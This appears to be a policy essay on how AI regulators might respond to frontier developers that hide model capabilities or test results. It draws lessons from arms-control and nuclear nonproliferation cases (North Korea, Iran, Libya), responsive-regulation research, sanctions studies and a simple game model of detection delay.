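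The overseer rarely knows at the start whether a developer is hiding something, and one that is will probably claim a misunderstanding. Chayes and Chayes treat unclear wording and lack of means as defences for a party that acted in good faith. An overseer can test such a defence by offering the help a confused developer would want, such as a written interpretation of the rule or a technician to help assemble the records. A developer that turns down the help and still doesn't produce the records has weakened its excuse.

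Some cases remain unclear even when everyone is sincere. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department set up a legal unit to check that tests of space-based missile defences complied with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit often approved a test because the device was too weak to work as a real weapon. Outsiders couldn't necessarily see those limits, and the rules the unit applied were classified. The Chayeses think the unit worked conscientiously but doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An overseer faces much the same problem when a developer judges its model harmless under its own unpublished criteria. Talks suit this kind of dispute because the two sides can agree on criteria that both can check.

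The clearest deliberate breach that the Chayeses discuss was of the same treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia, and claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The two governments argued about the radar for years, while the United States tied progress on further arms control to a solution. The Soviet government finally admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar, and the treaty remained in force throughout.

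The Chayeses cite Krasnoyarsk as evidence that a treaty can survive a serious violation. But the Americans went beyond dialogue, and their approach was close to conditional engagement, in which talks or benefits continue only while the violator meets stated conditions that the other side can check. Satellite photographs of the radar helped, because they left only its purpose in dispute. An overseer usually has no comparable way to observe a model on a developer's own servers.

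Earlier leniency may have contributed to the breach. The Soviet Union had placed other radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, arguably a violation, and the United States had not responded. Some observers thought the lack of response encouraged the Soviet government to build the next one even further inland. If a developer files a vague report and gets no response, it may likewise file a vaguer one next time.

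### Why detection alone may not deter

According to Downs and colleagues, the Chayeses also argued that a high chance of discovery can deter violators without any sanction, because it reduces what they expect to gain. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of discovery is not enough unless violators also fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. His better-known article on the subject is "After Detection—What?" (1961).

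The disagreement depends partly on how much of the gain the developer keeps after discovery. In the running example, the $2 billion gain comes from a year of sales. If discovery stops the sales after one month, the developer has gained little and might not have concealed the capability in the first place. If discovery takes a year, the developer already has all the money, and only a penalty can take it back. Openness can therefore partly replace a sanction, but only if it leads to quick discovery.

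Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the situation to what it was before the agreement. Iklé thought they deterred poorly, because a cheater gains if it gets away with it and is no worse off if it doesn't. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

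An overseer takes a restorative measure when it orders a developer to run the tests it skipped and publish the results it withheld. This may be the most urgent step, but other developers would see that the violator only had to do what honest companies had already done.

Iklé doubted that governments would do much more. He thought that public outrage fades quickly and that an injured government may value other policies more than punishing an evasion that has already succeeded. Australia was in a similar position in 2026, since its security agencies hoped that frontier developers would train models in the country. Iklé wrote that to deter cheating, governments had to show they would make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and risking a military contest. For an overseer, the equivalent would be paying for a long lawsuit and risking the loss of access to a developer's models and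 staff.

Roberts finds that by 2001 governments had created inspectorates, consultative commissions and other means of enforcement that Iklé had not foreseen, but persuading them to act together was still hard. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries in Iraq's, because the violations did not threaten them. Many allies also distrusted American evidence, though Roberts notes that disputing evidence can be more convenient than acting on it. AI overseers may find it easier to agree, since a model used around the world can endanger all their countries at once, but they would still need test records they all trust.

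### How long a secret has to last

Game theorists use a simple model to show how the prospect of future dealings can keep two parties honest, and how secrecy undermines that incentive. Suppose an overseer and a developer deal with each other over many rounds. In each round, the developer gets 3 points if both sides keep to their agreement and 5 if it cheats without the overseer noticing. Once the overseer notices, cooperation ends for good and the developer gets 1 point in every later round.

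How the developer weighs these amounts depends on its discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. The factor is close to 1 if the developer is patient, and lower if it is desperate for money this month or doubts that the arrangement will last.

If the developer always complies, its total is

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

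If it cheats and the overseer notices after one round, its total is

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when d is 0.5 or more. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the developer collects 5 twice before the breakdown, so d² must be at least 0.5, which puts d at about 0.71 or more. In general, if the cheating stays hidden for n rounds, the condition is dⁿ ≥ 0.5. The developer must value a payoff at the moment of discovery at least half as much as the same payoff today.

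| Rounds before the overseer notices | Lowest discount factor at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

If the overseer is slow to detect cheating, the arrangement therefore works only with more patient developers. If a company's only reason to discount the future is an interest rate of 8% a year, it would have to keep a secret for about nine years before cheating became worthwhile. But a frontier developer may discount the future much more heavily. If it thinks there is a 50% chance each year that a rival will overtake it or a new law will replace the arrangement, keeping the secret for about a year is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

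Uncertain detection has a similar effect. If the overseer has a 0.4 chance of noticing in each round, the developer needs a discount factor of at least 0.71, almost the same as if the overseer always noticed after two rounds. An overseer can therefore strengthen cooperation by finding out sooner, even if it can't raise the penalty. Frequent reports help only if they are truthful, so the overseer needs auditors, employees or records that the developer doesn't control.

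A threat to end cooperation forever may not be credible, since carrying it out usually hurts the overseer too. A shorter suspension can deter cheating if developers are patient. With a discount factor of 0.95, the figure Downs and colleagues use in their tariff model, two rounds without cooperation outweigh the gain from cheating if the overseer notices it after one round. If the overseer takes two rounds to notice, the suspension must last three.

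All of this assumes there will be later rounds in which to punish the cheating and repair the damage. If someone uses a hidden capability to release a pathogen, neither ending cooperation with the developer afterwards nor taking Iklé's restorative measures helps the victims, whose losses aren't included in the calculation.

The model also fails if cheating gives the developer such a lead that it no longer needs the overseer. Once a breakdown is worth 3 or more to the developer, complying is not worthwhile, however patient the developer is. Where one violation could do irreversible harm, the overseer can't rely on the threat of later punishment. It needs to check dangerous AI models before developers deploy them, and to restrict a suspect model at once and settle blame later.

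### Start with persuasion, then escalate

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining dialogue and punishment in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They reasoned that a regulator that punishes every violation will antagonise companies that meant to comply, while one that only persuades will let other companies exploit it. Since the regulator can't tell these companies apart in advance, it should start with persuasion and choose its next step based on how each company responds.

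Their regulator works up a pyramid of measures. It starts with persuasion, which it expects to settle most cases. If that fails, it issues a warning, and if the company still resists, it moves to civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company's conduct improves, the regulator moves back down. The severe measures at the top give companies a reason to respond to persuasion, even if the regulator hardly ever uses them.

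The European Commission could follow most of these steps with an AI developer. It could ask informally about an incident, then formally request documents, then impose a fine, and finally restrict the model. It could relax these measures as the developer handed over its records and fixed the problem. California's SB 53 does not give the state the power to restrict a model.

Concealment makes this method harder to use because the regulator has to know whether persuasion has worked before it can decide whether to escalate. A developer can attend every meeting, promise reforms and carry on as before. An early, friendly inquiry also alerts a dishonest developer, which can then delete or alter incriminating messages. A regulator that suspects concealment should probably secure the records before trying persuasion. If it can prove a deliberate lie, it has little reason to start with persuasion,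 and it should return to milder measures only after someone independent confirms that the developer's conduct has changed.

Ayres and Braithwaite built on a good deal of research, but few people had tested their whole theory before Nielsen and Parker's *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009). Nielsen and Parker examined how Australian firms experienced enforcement by the country's competition and consumer regulator, and separated two versions of the theory. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator matches its severity to the firm's last move. In the "restorative justice" version, the regulator treats the firm with respect and tries to repair the harm.

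The study found little evidence that the regulator practised tit for tat. Where it did, firms showed some signs of behaving better, but their attitudes did not improve. With the restorative approach, attitudes were better but there was no clear change in behaviour. An AI overseer should probably care more about behaviour, which gives tit for tat a slight advantage. But the evidence for it was weak, and the regulator practised it so rarely that the study is as much evidence about how hard the theory is to follow as about whether it works.

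Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) found similar trouble among inspectors in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, which combined observation, interviews and a survey. Different inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles kept them from using the style they thought most suitable. Businesses also tended to find the inspectors more coercive than the inspectors intended. A developer's lawyers could easily hear a threat in a question that an official meant as friendly.

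Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a regulation blog's review of the evidence, warns of favouritism and inconsistent enforcement when officials have wide discretion and little guidance, and says that differences between agencies or countries can weaken a whole system. In dealing with OpenAI, Australia stayed near the bottom of the pyramid while California went to court. A developer that sees this can't easily tell how the next overseer will treat its cooperation.

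### Why the success rate of sanctions misleads

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how often economic sanctions, such as trade bans and cuts in aid, change a government's behaviour. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the most widely used set of cases. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, they gave each of 115 cases two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By that measure, sanctions worked in 40 cases, or about 34%.

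In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 reported successes and accepted only five, about 4% of all the sanctions cases, including failures. He thought force had settled 18 of the others, and in eight he found no sign that the target had given in. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and could not decide about the remaining three.

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Hufbauer and his colleagues counted sanctions as successful if they contributed to a result, while Pape asked whether sanctions could work without force. The broader measure is more useful to an overseer that plans to combine penalties, talks and legal orders, though it is also easier to inflate. Both rates leave out cases where the threat of sanctions was enough to make the target comply.

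Suppose 20 governments consider building nuclear weapons. A credible threat of sanctions dissuades 15, and the other five go ahead because they want the weapons enough to accept sanctions. Sanctions then stop one of the five. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20%, although the policy prevented or stopped 16 of the 20 programmes. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the cases they can observe are those where the threat had already failed.

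The political scientist Nicholas Miller found this pattern in the record of nuclear programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, dates it to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made American threats credible and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. Since then, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of him.

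That fall could have other causes, such as the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miller's better evidence is that countries that depended on the United States for military or economic support were less likely to pursue weapons after the sanctions policy began. These countries often had American military protection too, which may have reduced their wish for a bomb, but many had it before the late 1970s, so it can't easily explain why their behaviour changed then. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's book for a 2019 roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found his argument about sanctions convincing.

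If AI developers respond in the same way, a fine will do more to deter other developers from hiding a capability than to change the behavior of one that has been hiding it for a year. An overseer that drops a penalty because it does not seem to be changing the violator's behavior may also stop deterring other developers. This supports the objection that talks reward concealment, but a penalty deters only if it is credible and large enough to matter.

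Threats of sanctions can also stop a nuclear weapons programme already under way. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that such threats work when a government depends on the United States and has underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. A developer that hid test results because it assumed nobody would act might likewise give in if an attorney general threatened to sue, but one that hid them despite expecting such a threat would not.

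Miller's later work suggests how an overseer might gain this kind of influence in advance. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power stations are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. The power programmes attract monitoring and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Similarly, a developer with large data centres and many customers in a country is easier to monitor and to hurt with sanctions than one that operates mostly elsewhere. This gives some support to the Australian agencies that wanted developers to train models in Australia, provided the government doesn't become too dependent on the developers to punish them.

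Heavy penalties carry their own risks. Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool* that anyone judging nonproliferation measures should consider the dangerous reactions they might provoke as well as their chance of success. A developer that expects a ruinous fine might delete records or shut out the external testers who could have found the problem.

### What rewards add

Governments can also offer a violator a reward for stopping. In *Getting What You Want* (2010), Miroslav Nincic argues that governments rely on threats more than the past results of threats justify, and describes two ways rewards can work. The first is a simple exchange, in which the other side gives up a particular activity for a particular benefit. The second is more ambitious and uses benefits to change what the other side wants, for example by strengthening people within it who gain from good relations.

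His argument draws on cases such as Iran and North Korea, so it is better at showing how rewards might work than how often they do. The exchange is the easier kind to apply to a developer, but other developers can copy it by hiding something to trade. A lasting change in what the developer wants would avoid that problem. An overseer might encourage such a change by giving a company's safety staff a direct channel to its board, so that the people who would rather disclose have more influence the next time.

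In *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), Rupal Mehta argues that states are most likely to give up nuclear weapons programmes when the United States offers rewards while also threatening military force. New leaders are also more likely to abandon a programme, since they have less invested in the old policy. Bas and Coe's bargaining theory would predict the first result, because a state has little reason to accept a modest reward if nothing bad happens when it refuses. But the United States chooses which states to threaten and reward, so some of the successes may be states that were already inclined to stop.

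No AI overseer can threaten anything like military force. The nearest equivalent is probably an order to take a model off the market, with an offer to lift the order once the developer hands over its records and lets outsiders test the model. Lifting the order would reward disclosure and containment without reducing the fine for the concealment.

The developer must also believe that the pressure will end if it complies. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once they reach a deal, and not always withhold it to win concessions in unrelated disputes. An AI overseer would find this harder, because it can't call off lawsuits that other governments have brought.

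## What happened when states negotiated over hidden nuclear programmes?

North Korea, Iran and Libya each hid nuclear work from inspectors and made a deal with other governments after the work became known. All three had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which committed them not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Libya gave up its equipment within months. North Korea stopped making plutonium for eight years, then resumed and tested a bomb. Iran accepted strict limits and kept to them until after the United States left the agreement.

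A state can get the explosive material for a bomb in two ways. It can run a reactor and chemically extract plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing, or it can enrich uranium, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, until the uranium contains enough of the isotope that splits easily. Satellites can spot reactors because they are large and give off heat, but centrifuge halls are much easier to hide.

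### North Korea's plutonium didn't match its waste

North Korea filed its first declaration with the IAEA in May 1992. It said it had reprocessed fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon only once, in 1990, and it showed inspectors the resulting plutonium and waste, which they sampled. By July the inspectors had found discrepancies, which the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes. The plutonium didn't fit North Korea's account of how long the fuel had been in the reactor. The plutonium and waste also didn't match each other, as they should have if both had come from a single batch. The agency couldn't rule out that North Korea had more plutonium, and didn't know whether the amount was "grams or kilograms".

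Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted to see two sites that they thought held nuclear waste. In September 1992 North Korea had briefly let them into one, a building under military control that appeared to have one storey. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them return, arguing that the site was military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board, made up of member governments, found it in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June.

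The inspectors could still have learned from the condition of the fuel in the reactor whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly removed the fuel in a way that made this impossible, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation). The main negotiations therefore began after North Korea had destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much it had hidden, and an AI developer could destroy similar evidence in an afternoon by deleting its test logs.

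Nobody outside North Korea has established the amount. The CIA's *Nuclear Weapons* (2002) says that American intelligence had believed since the early 1990s that the country had one or possibly two weapons. Hecker and Serbin's *North Korea Hinge Points* (2021) puts the number in 2000 at zero.

### A freeze now, full inspection later

The Clinton administration seriously considered bombing North Korea's nuclear sites. Former president Jimmy Carter visited the country in June 1994 and helped defuse the crisis, and the two governments signed the *Agreed Framework* (1994) on 21 October.

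North Korea agreed to freeze the small reactor, the reprocessing laboratory, the fuel plant and two much larger reactors it was still building. IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to verify the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for an international consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type common in civilian power stations, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to reduce trade barriers and give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

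The freeze prevented a lot of plutonium production. The CIA estimated that the small reactor could make about 6 kg a year and the two larger ones, once finished, about 275 kg a year together. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) estimated that the roughly 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor held 25–30 kg, enough for five or six weapons at about 5 kg each. At that rate, the small reactor could have produced enough for nine or ten weapons during the eight-year freeze, and the larger ones enough for about 55 a year. The larger reactors would have taken several years to complete, and North Korea never resumed work on them, even after the deal collapsed (Sigal and von Hippel 2023, reviewing Hecker's later book).

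North Korea didn't have to let inspectors fully check its original 1992 declaration until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before key nuclear components were to be delivered. In 2000 the IAEA calculated that the check would take three to four years. The components were due in mid-2005, so checking had to start by about mid-2002 at the latest. After 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea still wouldn't discuss a programme for the check.

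*Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009) reports that the United States spent $403.7 million on its part of the deal, mostly for oil. The reactors would have been worth far more, perhaps $5 billion, and South Korea was to pay most of the cost. But the consortium poured the first concrete only in August 2002 and formally ended the project in 2005, so North Korea never got the reactors, which were its main reward.

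### The second programme

American intelligence concluded in 2002 that North Korea had begun a centrifuge programme about two years earlier. The CIA thought a plant under construction might make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. American diplomats confronted North Korean officials in early October. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) reports that, according to the senior American envoy, Vice Foreign Minister Kang Sok Ju admitted to the programme. North Korea later denied having an enrichment programme.

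The deal then collapsed within 12 weeks. The dates in the table come from the IAEA's chronology, except the date of the meeting, which comes from Kerr. Manyin and Nikitin date the decision to stop the oil to October 2002 and North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty to December.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–5 October 2002 | American officials confront North Korea over enrichment |
| 14 November 2002 | The consortium suspends oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment |
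| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze |
| 22 December 2002 | It starts cutting seals and disabling cameras |
| 27 December 2002 | It orders the inspectors to leave |
| 11 January 2003 | Its withdrawal from the treaty takes effect, by its own account |
| 9 October 2006 | It reportedly carries out its first nuclear test |

Harrison argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that the Bush administration had overstated its evidence. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a modern plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. This proves that it had an enrichment programme by then and makes it hard to believe that it had done nothing earlier, but it doesn't show how advanced the programme was in 2002. The CIA's forecast for the middle of the decade was probably too early. Still, any enrichment plant would have broken a 1992 agreement between the two Koreas, which North Korea had promised in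 1994 to carry out.

### Did the 1994 deal reward cheating?

In the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Dilemma* (2003), the nonproliferation specialist Henry Sokolski argued that Washington had rewarded North Korea for breaking the rules. North Korea had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, thrown out inspectors and threatened to withdraw. Washington then offered it a power station and excused it from the immediate inspections that any other state would have faced. Sokolski warned that another such deal would show other governments seeking a bomb that they could win large concessions in the same way. He also thought the promised reactors were a poor choice because they were large enough to produce twice as much plutonium as those they replaced.

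*North Korea and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Spring, Hwang and Wortzel, 2002), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, likewise called North Korea's strategy blackmail. It argued that the United States and its allies should stop food and fuel aid until North Korea responded to diplomacy. President George W. Bush put the argument more simply in March 2003, saying that the United States had honoured its side of the agreement and North Korea hadn't (Nautilus Institute, *DPRK Briefing Book*).

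Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010. *Hinge Points* (2023), which he wrote with Serbin, argues that North Korea's leaders pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons at the same time so that they could fall back on one if the other failed. On this view, a secret enrichment programme didn't prove that the diplomacy was fake. It also argues that Washington made several decisions, which it calls "hinge points", without comparing the technical risk of keeping a flawed deal with the risk of ending it.

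In 2002, the Bush administration ended the deal with North Korea over an unfinished enrichment plant. This also removed the limits on North Korea's plutonium, which was in fuel rods and ready for extraction. North Korea may have made enough plutonium for five more warheads between 2002 and 2007, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a report for the US Congress. Hecker and Serbin estimate that it had material for four to six weapons in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020, though they stress that the figures are very uncertain.

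Hecker is right about the immediate consequences. Washington gave up inspectors and seals at the one site where it knew North Korea could make plutonium, and had no way to stop what followed. The United States contributed $90.5 million to the consortium in 2002, a modest price for keeping the fuel rods sealed. The consortium could have suspended work on the reactors, which North Korea wanted most, and kept sending oil for as long as the inspectors stayed. North Korea might have refused, but the consortium would have lost little by making the offer.

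His argument doesn't answer Sokolski's worry about other governments. The secret enrichment programmes in Iran and Libya began before 1994, so the North Korean deal can't have inspired them, though it may have encouraged both governments to continue. It is also uncertain how long the freeze would have been useful. If North Korea had finished a large centrifuge plant while still receiving oil, it would have been paid to give up one route to a bomb while it took the other.

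Later deals gave both sides more evidence. In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down and disable Yongbyon in stages, and the IAEA confirmed in July that five facilities had shut down. The United States supplied heavy fuel oil worth $146 million. Throughout this time North Korea had been secretly helping Syria build a plutonium reactor, which Israel bombed that September. The United States kept quiet about North Korea's role for months. According to Hecker and Serbin, this silence seemed to excuse North Korea, and the country could have reversed the disablement of Yongbyon in less than a year. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

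In 2012, by contrast, the Obama administration was reluctant to reward bad behaviour and ended a new deal because North Korea tried to launch a satellite. The deal would have put observers back at Yongbyon and stopped the centrifuges there in return for food aid. North Korea doubled the size of the enrichment plant over the next couple of years. Hecker thinks the failed launch posed a tiny technical risk compared with what the United States lost by ending the deal, and the plant's growth supports his view.

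### Iran before 2015

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that it wasn't yet obliged to declare Natanz. This was a reasonable legal defence, because the IAEA rules that applied to Iran at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors then found that Iran had imported uranium without reporting it and secretly used some of it to test centrifuges, for which it had no such defence. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years.

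Britain, France and Germany chose to negotiate before asking for sanctions. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and give inspectors wider access, and in November 2004 it accepted a broader suspension while the talks continued. The Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently in return for trade, technology and reactor fuel, but Iran wanted to keep a limited programme. One of its proposals in spring 2005 was to start with about 3,000 centrifuges and add more later. The Europeans refused. Iran resumed converting uranium into gas that August and restarted enrichment in early 2006.

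One argument for pressure is that the talks gave Iran time to improve its conversion plant while its case stayed out of the Security Council. Supporters of dialogue can reply that Iran enriched no uranium at Natanz during the suspension, and that the Europeans turned down a smaller programme than the one they later had to accept. By 2015 Iran had installed around 19,000 centrifuges. Bas and Coe's theory that late deals have to be more generous fits this history fairly well, although nobody knows whether Iran would have stopped at 3,000 centrifuges.

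Fordow was harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Iran had built this second enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It disclosed the plant to the IAEA in a letter on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. The letter looks like a confession from a government that expected exposure, and Iran would have earned little leniency for it under the sliding scale that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. Iran again claimed to be following the 180-day rule, but in 2003 it had accepted a stricter one, which required it to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. Iran said it had since gone back to the old rule, but the IAEA replied that Iran couldn't do so on its own.

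The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 and tightened them sharply in 2010. American and European restrictions on Iranian oil and banks followed, and by 2013 Iran was exporting roughly half as much oil as before. American and Iranian officials were also meeting secretly in Oman. In June 2013, Iranian voters elected a more conciliatory president, Hassan Rouhani. Iran and six powers reached an interim deal that November and a full one on 14 July 2015.

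### Limits that inspectors could count

The 2015 agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set numerical limits that inspectors could check.

| Subject | Main limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
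| Making of centrifuge parts | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium from mines | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

Iran also shipped out most of its enriched uranium and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. The Obama administration estimated that these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one weapon from two or three months to about a year. Iran kept its ability to enrich, its scientists, and thousands of centrifuges that went into storage under IAEA seal.

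The agreement also included a snapback, a provision that quickly restores suspended penalties if one side breaks its promises. Any of the other parties could complain to the Security Council, and the sanctions would return unless the council voted within 30 days to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto keeping them suspended, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran by blocking their return.

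The negotiators handled Iran's past weapons work more gently. The IAEA reviewed it under a separate plan and reported in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives before the end of 2003. The agency found that some activities had continued after that, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009. Iran hadn't answered every question fully, and it denied ever having had a weapons programme. The IAEA's board closed the investigation anyway, and sanctions relief began the next month.

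This compromise got the limits into force sooner, but Iran benefited because it never had to admit what it had done. It also left the inspectors with an incomplete account to check against later discoveries. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of documents on the old weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA later found traces of uranium at places Iran hadn't declared, and spent years asking for explanations. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, citing its failure to explain such material.

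### Who broke the Iranian deal

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected to the deal's terms, complaining that the main limits would expire, that it didn't cover missiles, and that Iran could spend its new income on armed groups in the region. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits, and they continued to report this for about a year after the withdrawal.

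Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. Critics of the deal see this as evidence that Iran had kept everything it needed to expand enrichment quickly. Defenders point out that the expansion began only after Iran had lost the benefits it was promised. Both can be true, because a deal that leaves a capability in place depends on continued benefits or a continued threat. It is impossible to know whether Iran would have kept to the limits until they expired if the benefits had continued.

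Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In late August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was legal. The snapback restored the penalty as designed, but it couldn't get inspectors back into the damaged sites, which Iran had already closed to them.

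A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. The heaviest fighting had ended by April, but talks on new nuclear limits never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other site.

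The IAEA last located Iran's most highly enriched uranium in June 2025, when there was 440.9 kg of it, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The agency now can't say where that uranium is, and it has lost track of almost 8,600 kg of less enriched material. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told it about shortly before the 2025 war, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The strikes clearly did a lot of damage, and Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, said in October 2026 that he had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But inspectors, who had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, knew much less about the most dangerous material afterwards.

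Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November 2026 that inspectors would not return to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that the request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A government with something to hide would find that a convenient excuse, but it is also a real concern for any state that expects another attack, since a damage report would help the attacker choose targets. On 18 November Grossi told the board that he couldn't confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful and called for a return to negotiations, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

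### Libya gave up the equipment itself

Libya had secretly bought centrifuges, uranium gas and weapon-design documents from the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. It also had chemical weapons. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence and offered to talk. The British and Americans kept the talks secret for nine months.

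Libya admitted little at first. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American and British experts first visited Libyan weapons sites later that month, and on 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure probably wasn't the only cause of the decision, since talks were already under way, but it made further denial much harder.

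The removal was fast. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew key documents and components to Tennessee, and in March a ship carried away hundreds of tons of equipment. The IAEA inspected what was left and checked Libya's account of its purchases. The agency's board found Libya in breach of its obligations, but it reported this to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya for cooperating. Washington lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

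In "Who 'Won' Libya?" (*International Security*, 2005/06), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock examined why Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Some officials credited the invasion of Iraq, and others patient diplomacy. Jentleson and Whytock compared the successful negotiations with earlier American attempts to change Libya's behaviour, including the bombing of 1986, and credited a combination of pressure and diplomacy. The pressure had to be credible and the demands proportionate to it, so Washington demanded a change of policy, not a change of regime. Each side also had to give something in return for the other's concessions. The strategy worked because years of sanctions and low oil income had made influential Libyans want foreign trade and investment.

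The sequence of events supports them. In 1999 Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Secret talks with American officials began that year, well before the invasion of Iraq. In 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to compensate the families, and the UN lifted the sanctions permanently. Libyan leaders could therefore see that other governments kept their side of a bargain. The invasion may still have sped up Libya's decision to disarm, and a single case can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

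Opponents of rewarding violators could also point out that Libya's only penalty for its nuclear deception was losing the equipment. But Libya had spent a great deal of money on that equipment and was left with neither a bomb nor any part of its enrichment programme, so other governments would have had little reason to follow its example.

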